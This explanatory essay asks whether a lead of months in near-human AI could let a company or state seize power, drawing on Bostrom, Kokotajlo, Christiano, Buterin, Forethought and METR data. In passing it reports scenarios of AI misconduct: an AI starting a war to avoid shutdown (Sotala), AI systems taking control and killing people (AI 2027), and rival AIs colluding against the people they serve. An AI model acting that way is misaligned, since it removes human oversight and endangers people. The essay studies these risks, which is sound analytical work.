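# Whether a lead in near-human-level AI is decisive when rivals hold similar systems

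## What a lead is, and what it would mean for it to be decisive

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is decisive if it puts a person, a company or a country so far ahead that nobody else can stop them from taking control. Some writers fear that a lead of a few months would be enough, even with AI of roughly human ability. Others answer that rivals with similar AI would be able to stop the leader, so only AI far beyond human ability could make a lead decisive.

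Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has systems six months ahead of anyone else's and wants to take over the company's home country. The systems write software, plan campaigns, draft legal arguments and look for security holes about as well as skilled people do, and the company can run many copies at once. Judges could order the company to stop, police could arrest its managers, and utilities could cut the power to its data centres. If it came to fighting, the company would have no tanks to match the army's. Competing firms would have models about as good as the leader's were six months earlier, and could lend them to the government. Foreign governments, some with nuclear weapons, might also step in.

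A head of state is in a different position from a chief executive, because police and soldiers already take orders from the head of state. A coup would then depend on whether they kept obeying plainly illegal orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, treats company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt one.

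### Levels of ability

Near-human-level AI roughly matches skilled people across most mental work, though it is better at some tasks and worse at others. Superhuman AI is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work, including strategy and research. Much of the literature is about systems in the wide gap between the two. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, which is well above near-human level. Forethought writes about AI that surpasses top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, so its warnings don't automatically apply to a leader whose AI is about as good as a competent professional.

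Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developer or operator intends, whether or not that intention is good. A system that faithfully helps its owner overthrow a government is aligned in this sense. A system is misaligned if it pretends to help while pursuing some aim of its own.

### What counts as winning

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state, or over the world, by a person or small group. A president could carry one out without military force by using AI to find legal loopholes, harass opponents and remove checks until the legislature no longer matters. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes such seizures from slower routes to a similar end, in which a few actors become rich enough to bypass institutions or the public loses its ability to follow what is going on. The slower routes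 can make a power grab easier, since money buys influence and a confused public resists less, but they can also concentrate power without one.

The usual term for a winning lead is a "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The ability to topple one government does not meet this definition, and neither does the ability to kill millions of people in a war that the attacker then loses. A superiority that allows that much harm is sometimes called a major strategic advantage, and it would still be frightening.

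Bostrom's wording leaves open how anyone would recognise complete domination. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale offers a test that is easier to apply. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, without anyone's help, keep developing its technology while stopping all others from developing stronger technology than its own. Foreign governments could stay in office under these conditions, but the actor would still come to dominate them in time.

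Pimpale also adds a condition that Bostrom keeps separate, that the holder would plausibly be willing to use the advantage. A disease that killed 99% of humanity might be useful to a terrorist group with immunity to it, but no democratic government would consider releasing it. For some years early in the Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower was unwilling to accept the number of deaths, and the opportunity passed. The condition helps predict what governments will do, but it matters less for whether rivals could stop a power grab, because anyone attempting one is already willing to use the advantage.

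Bostrom's term also covers only control of the whole world. Control of a single country is much easier to win. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of them carried out by a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. No such shortcut exists for the world as a whole. 80,000 Hours observes that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so a person who captured one might still be far from controlling the world.

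In economic terms, whether a lead is decisive depends on the leader's size relative to the rest of the world. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make the team's effort worth about ten trillion dollars, still a modest share of world output. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

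The two scales are connected, though. If the country where a coup succeeds also leads the world in AI, its new ruler inherits the lead along with an army, a tax base and most of the chips. Forethought considers this a possible path from control of one country to control of the world. A lead too small for a company to take over the world might be large enough for a captured state, depending on how far behind the other powers are by then.

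### Months, ability and copies

Being ahead in AI can mean different things, and arguments about decisive leads often switch between them. A lead, in the strict sense, is the time before the next actor can do what the leader can do now. A capability gap is the difference between what the two actors' systems can do at the same moment. The same lead can produce very different gaps. If some ability doubled every six months, a six-month lead would make the leader twice as good as its rival, and if it doubled every month, 64 times as good.

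Most claims that a short lead could be decisive depend on a lead of months becoming a large lead in ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that a lead of mere months could decide the outcome, because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. His claim is about a period of explosive progress, so it gives no reason to think that a six-month lead would be decisive while both sides stay near human level. Bostrom argues similarly, in Grace's summary, that if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts out just behind the leader may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

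An actor can lead in the number of copies it runs as well as in the ability of its model. Once a model is trained, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies around the clock, provided that a copy needs no more computation than a human brain. The copies might also think much faster than people, doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. Two actors with the same model can therefore be badly mismatched if one has far more chips. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips and China had about 15%. A Chinese lab that stole the best American model that month would have closed the gap in ability, but American copies could still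 have outnumbered Chinese ones by very roughly five to one.

It is much less clear how far running more copies of a system can make up for lower ability. A thousand copies will search a large body of software for flaws far faster than one copy, but they may not plan a coup any better than one copy if a better plan takes insight that none of them has.

A lead on any of these measures doesn't help a usurper whose opponents can use the same systems. A company that sells its best model to everyone, including the courts, the army and its competitors, may top every ranking and still have no capability gap over its customers. Grace goes further, arguing that the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, so long as many different parties control them. A would-be usurper needs exclusive access, meaning that a few people can use powerful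 AI and their opponents cannot, and that access has to last. For every route to domination, Pimpale asks how long someone would have to control the system to complete it. Six months is ample for a plan that takes a week, but it may be no use for one that involves building factories and an army of robots, because competitors will have caught up with the system that designed the robots by the time they are ready.

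### Who could stop the leader

Every usurper inside a country faces opposition from domestic institutions such as courts, legislatures, electoral commissions and the civil service. The strength of these institutions depends mostly on other people's willingness to act on their decisions. Officials can delay an order, refuse it or leak it to the press. 80,000 Hours points out that having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions, and that the people in charge will fight to stay there. A state can also put pressure on a company without having better AI. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. But the American military also depended on Anthropic. Segal notes that it was using the company's Claude model in its operations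 in Iran at the time.

Armed forces can defeat a usurper or install one. Mature democracies see very few coups, which Forethought attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting their fellow soldiers to be loyal too. This check would weaken if machines that obey one person replaced the soldiers, but a small lead in AI does not by itself bring that about, because someone must first order the machines, build them and put them into service.

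Competing firms matter because they are the most likely to have AI comparable to the leader's. They can help a government test the leader's systems for hidden loyalties, fix the software flaws that the leader hoped to exploit, or sell officials advice as good as the leader's. This is the most direct argument against small leads being decisive, and even Forethought, which rates the danger of AI-enabled coups as alarmingly high, accepts part of it. Forethought writes that if everyone had the relevant capabilities, it would still be hard for a small group to take over a country, because different actors "could keep each other in check". But it worries that this rough parity, in which the main rivals have AI of similar ability, will not last.

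Other states are the hardest opponents for anyone trying to take over the whole world. They have territory, industry and armies that the usurper does not control, and they can steal a leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. Some can also threaten to destroy the usurper's cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore concludes that AI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. That takes much more than good software, though a usurper who wants only one country may not need to do it.

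### Who is ahead in December 2026

No company is far ahead among publicly available models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first across eleven commercially valuable fields but rates it bad at software engineering. Current systems are similarly uneven, above human level in some fields and unreliable in others. China's strength is spread across more companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone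 can download and run them, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found the best of these about three months behind the leading American models. These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Labs have stronger systems in house than the ones they sell, and Forethought notes that they use new models internally for months before release, so a leading lab's real advantage could be larger than the public rankings suggest.

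The case against fearing small leads is that as long as rivals have AI of similar ability, they can block anyone who is only slightly ahead. On this view, a lead is decisive only if the leader has superhuman AI and the rivals do not. A superhuman system that ignores its owner's wishes would not give its owner power, so anyone who wins this way must first have solved the problem of aligning superhuman AI.

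## Does the level reached decide, or the gap between rivals?

An actor might dominate its rivals because its AI has reached a particular level, or because its AI is far enough ahead of theirs. On the threshold view, an AI at that level beats any AI below it, so a rival slightly behind loses as surely as one far behind. On the gap view, a rival slightly behind can usually defend itself, however advanced both systems are.

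Suppose AI ability comes in numbered levels, with the leader at level *a* and its nearest rival at level *b*. On the threshold view, the leader dominates if *a* ≥ *N* > *b*, where *N* is the critical level. On the gap view, it dominates if *a* − *b* ≥ *D*, where *D* is the gap it needs. If *N* is 20, the threshold view implies that an actor at level 20 dominates one at level 19, but an actor at level 19 does not dominate one at level 1. On the gap view with *D* at 15, both results are reversed. The two views differ most on close races, and AI development in late 2026 is a close race, at least among public models.

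In an essay, Paul Christiano described what people who expect a sudden jump in AI believe: "Whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage." Christiano rejects this threshold view. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued over the essay in a published exchange, in which Yudkowsky defended the idea of a sudden jump. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a wiki page on the dispute, tentatively suggests that Christiano disagrees because the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back fairly effectively.

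The level and the gap could both matter, because the lead an actor needs may shrink as AI gets stronger. Overpowering a state might take an enormous lead at near-human level, while at a much higher level a small lead might be enough to build a weapon that no less advanced rival can resist. Some abilities are all-or-nothing. For example, an enemy can still retaliate if a system finds nine in ten of its nuclear submarines, but not if a slightly better system finds them all.

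A level of capability can also matter because reaching it opens a gap between rivals. If AI that can do AI research greatly speeds up progress, the first actor to have it may soon be far ahead, and its rivals would then lose because of that gap.

### Level 30 against level 15

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the idea that countries should race to build AGI. For most of their paper they grant that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but they question this in the fourth section. They suggest that AI may improve continuously, with no single step large enough to let the leader dominate everyone behind it. People who favour racing seem to imagine such a step, a level *N* at which AI dominates everyone with weaker AI, including those at level *N* − 1. Very advanced AI might dominate rivals who had only today's systems but not rivals slightly behind it. To dominate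 its competitors, the leader might need to be at level 30 while they are at level 15.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has a scale that places AI systems at level 15 or level 30. The example shows that the threshold view needs its own argument, not that the view is false.

The paper gives a reason to think the necessary gap is large, at least in the short term. It cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023), who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that countries could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. In their view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed slowly compared with other AI, so a country with the best models may still be unable to manufacture weapons much faster than its enemies. It would then need something else,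 such as a new kind of weapon or much better strategy, to undermine their nuclear deterrents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest this would take a swift and very substantial lead.

The paper starts out sceptical that anyone could get that far ahead, because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's. However, better AI might find more efficient ways to train its successor, which might then do the same. The paper leaves open whether that process would eventually stall.

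Rivals who fall behind can also steal the leader's model. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. A thief that is good enough at running and improving the stolen model could then catch up, however far behind it had been. Rivals can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and they would have the strongest incentive to do so when the leader seemed about to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't treat any of this as conclusive, because AI might also help companies defend themselves, and nobody knows how far states would go to stop each other.

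An intelligence explosion, in which each AI system quickly builds a better one, could turn a small lead into a huge gap before rivals could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, however, that a decisive strategic advantage requires some person or group to stay in control of the leading systems, and that very fast, careless progress makes losing control more likely. The leader's AI might take over, or society might break down under one disruption after another.

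This reply is weaker than the rest of the argument because it does not show that rivals with slightly weaker AI could stop the leader's system. If the leader kept control, the objection would still stand. The reply does give a government good reason to doubt that winning the race would be worthwhile, which is the paper's main concern. The paper's conclusion is modest. In a table of illustrative payoffs, it lowers the value of racing while the other side holds back. That value falls from 4 to 3, the same as when both sides hold back.

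### A short lead when progress is fast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, made the best-developed case on the other side in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). A soft takeoff is a gradual one, without a sudden jump to superhuman AI. Kokotajlo agrees that the gap between rivals is what matters, but argues that when progress is fast enough, a rival only a short time behind can be far behind in capability.

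Kokotajlo starts from Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that in the industrial era, a lead of about 30 years over everyone else would have been enough to take over the world. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years would be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be. He put the chance that a single project would be able to take over in such a world at 30% or more.

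The 30-year figure comes from military history. One iron-hulled steamship of 1860 could have defeated all the ships in the best fleets of 1850 together, and later ships made the steamships obsolete in turn. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit how many of the older planes the newer ones could shoot down. Small, technologically advanced nations have repeatedly beaten large empires. Kokotajlo also uses chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about that advantage over the whole world of 1910.

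Kokotajlo argues that a leading project could get far enough ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of everyone, even if the others jointly discover much more. Spying and leaks would erode the lead, but he expected them to speed up much less than research would, since they depend on people and institutions. England failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself because entrepreneurs and spies smuggled it out, but an AI company has fewer possible leaks to prevent than a national economy does.

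Kokotajlo overstates how much a small lead is worth. He imagines a leader whose advantage shrinks from a year to six months, and says this would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months is like 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster. The best open-weight models trail the leading American ones by roughly three months. For a lead that short to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 120 times faster, which is outside his range. Even if the rest of his argument is right, leads as short as today's would be decisive only during extremely fast progress.

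Christiano argued that a project that kept its discoveries to itself would fall behind unless it had a very rich backer. It would still have to buy chips, energy and other companies' technology, and projects that sold their discoveries would have more money for these. Kokotajlo replied that investors might pay for a few years of secrecy, or that a government might do so by taxing the rest of the economy. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about private companies.

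Another objection was that the 30-year figure came from great powers, which already had a large share of the world's wealth. A project that spends a billion dollars a year would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy, so a lead that would let a great power conquer its neighbours may not help a company that small. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight a war against the United States, because it could take over the government from inside with better lobbying and activism, and "some skullduggery".

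He found the most serious mistake himself, a few months after writing the essay, and explained it in a later review. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 ideas a year, it is a year ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put it only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

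Kokotajlo compares rival AI projects to two cars that speed up one after the other on the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but if the first car entered three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead. Projects keep their leads in the same way if they all keep their ideas secret. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, these act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

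He concluded that the original argument was wrong and gave up the claim that a leader could easily stay ahead for long enough while everyone sped up. He still believed that a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era, that leads of a few months to three years are common, and that a company doing about 30% of the important research would probably be able to win.

### What the precedents involved

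To support the fear that a small lead could be decisive, a precedent must involve a small lead and a loser with similar weapons. Few of Kokotajlo's examples meet both conditions.

| Precedent | Lead | Did the loser have comparable weapons? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron steamships against the fleets of 1850 | About 10 years | No | An imagined battle; rival navies soon had their own |
| Aircraft built 30 years apart | 30 years | No | An imagined battle |
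| Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru | Hard to express in years | No steel armour, horses or guns | Spain conquered both empires |
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | Small | Yes, and sometimes more cannon | Portugal took several key ports |
| United States and the atomic bomb | 4 years | No atomic bomb, but a huge army | No domination |

Rival navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were fairly evenly matched because each copied the others quickly. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a stronger one the next year. When Britain introduced the Dreadnought battleship in 1906, Germany had its own version in service within three years. Kokotajlo observes that several of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. This fits well with the view that the gap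 between rivals decides the outcome, since countries that had overwhelmed distant empires were unable to do the same to each other.

Kokotajlo's comparison between 1939 and 1910 also has a practical problem. Readers pointed out that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in a world whose industry could not supply them. He thought Germany would have conquered western Europe first and rebuilt its supplies there. One reader offered the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 as a more recent example of a gap close to 30 years. The heavy weapons in the country mostly dated from the Soviet war, which ended in 1989. The Americans' lead was large enough to bring down the Taliban government within weeks, but it was too small, or of the wrong kind, to control the country, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

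The conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers of the early 1500s, are the strongest historical evidence that a modest advantage can be decisive. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, stresses how little they started with. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months, although Spain needed another four decades to complete its control.

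Kokotajlo does not think that technology alone explains this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo also credits the conquistadors' strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests, including Spain's in the Canary Islands. He concludes that an AI system might take over without godlike weapons if it is somewhat better than its opponents at planning and persuasion. It could do this by advising one group of people in a conflict with another.

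However, these small forces did not win alone. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and would have welcomed any chance to end it. Smallpox had also killed many people on both sides, and Pizarro reached the Incas during a civil war and a plague. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three long histories of the period.

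The Aztecs and Incas had also never faced horses, steel armour or guns, and no neighbouring power could supply these. So their defeat is weak evidence about rivals who are only a few months behind and have nearly the same weapons as the attacker. In a closer case, the Spanish governor sent a similarly armed force, twice the size of Cortés's, to Mexico to arrest him. Cortés attacked by surprise, won, and added the survivors to his own army. This shows that similar weapons don't guarantee a stalemate, but Cortés had no lead in technology and won through surprise and skill.

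Of the three cases, Afonso de Albuquerque's campaign for Portugal in the Indian Ocean is the best test of the gap view. His opponents had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did, though Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. Afonso took important ports from much richer states, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and with local allies whom Kokotajlo calls crucial. He never tried to conquer the empires behind those ports, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed. A small lead over well-armed opponents brought Portugal a great deal of trade and some territory, but fell far short of giving it domination.

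Christiano raised a different doubt about the colonial cases. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that Europe gained control of much of the world by 1700, before world economic growth had visibly accelerated. Christiano answered that Europe was already growing very fast by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was high by historical standards. Sustained over the 6,000 years before 1000 AD, it would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the precedent. If Christiano is right, the conquistadors' advantage was an early sign of a wider gap that had been opening for centuries, which makes it a poorer model for a lead of a few months.

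### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Kokotajlo uses the case to show that leads can survive espionage, because the Soviets had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb.

But the monopoly did not bring domination. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, and bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet defences. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

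This counts against the threshold view, because the atomic bomb, which a country either had or didn't have, looked more like a threshold than any other technology before AI. It counts less against Kokotajlo's 30-year estimate, since four years of progress at the ordinary pace of the 1940s is far less than 30. But no president was willing to start a preventive war, so nobody found out what a more ruthless government could have done with the same weapons, and a usurper might be that ruthless. Such a government would still have had to conquer and hold a vast country with a small number of bombs.

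### Catastrophic harm without domination

The monopoly did give the United States the power to kill millions of people. In a 2018 chapter on how AI could cause a catastrophe, Kaj Sotala argued that people who ask only about decisive strategic advantages overlook this kind of power. He called it a major strategic advantage, and defined a catastrophe as an event that kills around ten million people or more.

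Sotala was mainly concerned with AI systems that act on goals of their own. A system with a major strategic advantage might attack even if it expected to lose, if doing nothing looked worse. For example, if it believed its developers were about to shut it down, a war that distracted them might be its best chance of surviving. The same reasoning applies to people. A chief executive who expects to go to prison after a failed power grab may be more willing to threaten a catastrophe than one who could return to running the company.

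A small lead in AI may be enough for a major strategic advantage, and in some cases no lead is necessary. This is a middle position between fearing every lead and fearing only overwhelming ones. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities, although neither could dominate the other. Rough parity made each side afraid to attack, but it would not have protected the cities if one side had attacked anyway. So rivals with similar AI could stop a usurper from taking control of the world and still be unable to prevent a great many deaths. They might also give in to some of the usurper's demands to avoid those deaths.

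How much superiority domination takes depends on how vulnerable everyone else is, just as a new virus is a much smaller threat to a country that can detect it within days and filter the air in its buildings. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks one of the best-known AI scenarios is wrong about defence.

### Whether the defenders stand still

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes the development of superhuman AI by 2027. By 2030 the result is either near-utopia or the death of everyone. In the extinction ending, AI systems take control of much of the economy and then kill people with biological weapons.

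Buterin responded in July 2025 that the leading AI wins because the scenario lets its powers of attack grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. He finds this inconsistent because the scenario also has medicine curing cancer by 2029, and a world with such medicine should be much better at stopping a designed disease. He makes similar arguments about hacking, where AI can help write software with far fewer flaws, and about persuasion, where people's own AI could warn them when another system is manipulating them.

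In this version of the gap view, defenders can use AI weaker than the leader's best model, as long as it is good enough to block the particular attacks the leader would need. The view is most convincing when progress is slow, because people then have time to install filters, rewrite software and test new vaccines. If the gap opens within weeks, better defences may be designed long before they are in place.

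In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin also explained when he thinks a small lead would matter more. He said that if every AI grows exponentially, the existing ratios of power stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, an actor that is slightly ahead pulls further away. The worst case is a single leap, such as a discovery in nanotechnology or a change that multiplies computing power by 100, because whoever makes it first could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else. This case is close to the threshold view, and Buterin's confidence in defence depends on such a leap not happening.

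Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay to add his own comments. The AI 2027 scenario itself poses a difficulty for Buterin, because its rival American and Chinese AI systems have broadly similar abilities but make a deal with each other at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve. By then, people also rely on AI to run the factories and institutions that would have to build any new defences. In his earlier essay on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo noted that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso succeeded even though they were also fighting other Europeans during their conquests, and he expected AI systems to do the same. If he is right, AI as good as the leader's protects a country only if that AI stays on the country's side.

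## How a lead grows and how rivals catch up

Rivals can restrain a leader only while their AI is nearly as good as the leader's. The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a lag of a few months creates. The best-known measure of that speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, which can be very different from how long the model takes.

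### From months to a capability gap

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a time horizon is measured. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Performance varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but of the tasks around that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

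According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). If horizons double every *D* months, a leader *L* months ahead has a horizon 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as its rival's.

| Lead | Ratio of horizons, doubling every 7 months | Ratio of horizons, doubling every 3.6 months |
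|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

A lead of just over three months now gives the same advantage that six months gave in early 2025.

The doubling time is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error of 10% either way would put the six-month ratio between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons of individual models are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would shift the leader's and the rival's horizons alike, so it would mostly cancel out of the ratio between them.

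A ratio of horizons also does not exactly measure a ratio of abilities. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this has little effect on comparisons between them. The evidence for very long tasks is thin, though. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

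A more important limitation is that most of the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while a power grab depends heavily on judgement about people and institutions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

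*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If real work is the better guide, a six-month lead is worth less than a factor of 3.2, perhaps much less.

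Gaps in test scores between the leading firms are so small that the choice of test setup can reverse them, and they don't translate into a lead in months. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to November 2026 posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%.

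The most useful figure for the gap between American and Chinese AI is the three-month lag Raschka found for the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. At the current doubling time, a three-month lag is a ratio of about 1.8. But the true lead is six months if an American lab's best unreleased model is three months ahead of its public one and the Chinese lab has nothing better in house.

### AI that speeds up AI research

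A lead can grow if the leader's AI helps to build its successor. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The finding surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

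Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a rival when its AI doubles the pace of its research. Over the next three months, the leader makes six months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes three, so the gap grows from three months of progress to six. The rival then reaches the same point and doubles its pace too. It is still three months behind in time, but it is now twice as far behind in capability.

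Whether this continues depends on a feedback loop that Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson uses METR's findings to reassess each stage.

He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ability brought a large rise in useful labour. He is less sure about the second stage, because AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and extra labour may achieve little if experiments are the bottleneck. Research at Anthropic doubled in speed without a matching acceleration in computing power, which rules out the strictest version of this worry. But the limit might still apply later, especially if the benefits of the best new methods appear only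 in larger training runs.

Diminishing returns would appear in the third stage, since good ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Recent progress has been slightly better than Davidson expected here too. Overall, he considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before but says it "still could go either way".

Davidson has also estimated a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation of AI research bring three years' worth of progress, nine times the normal pace. At that pace, a rival three months behind at the start would be about 27 months of normal progress behind by the time it automated its own research.

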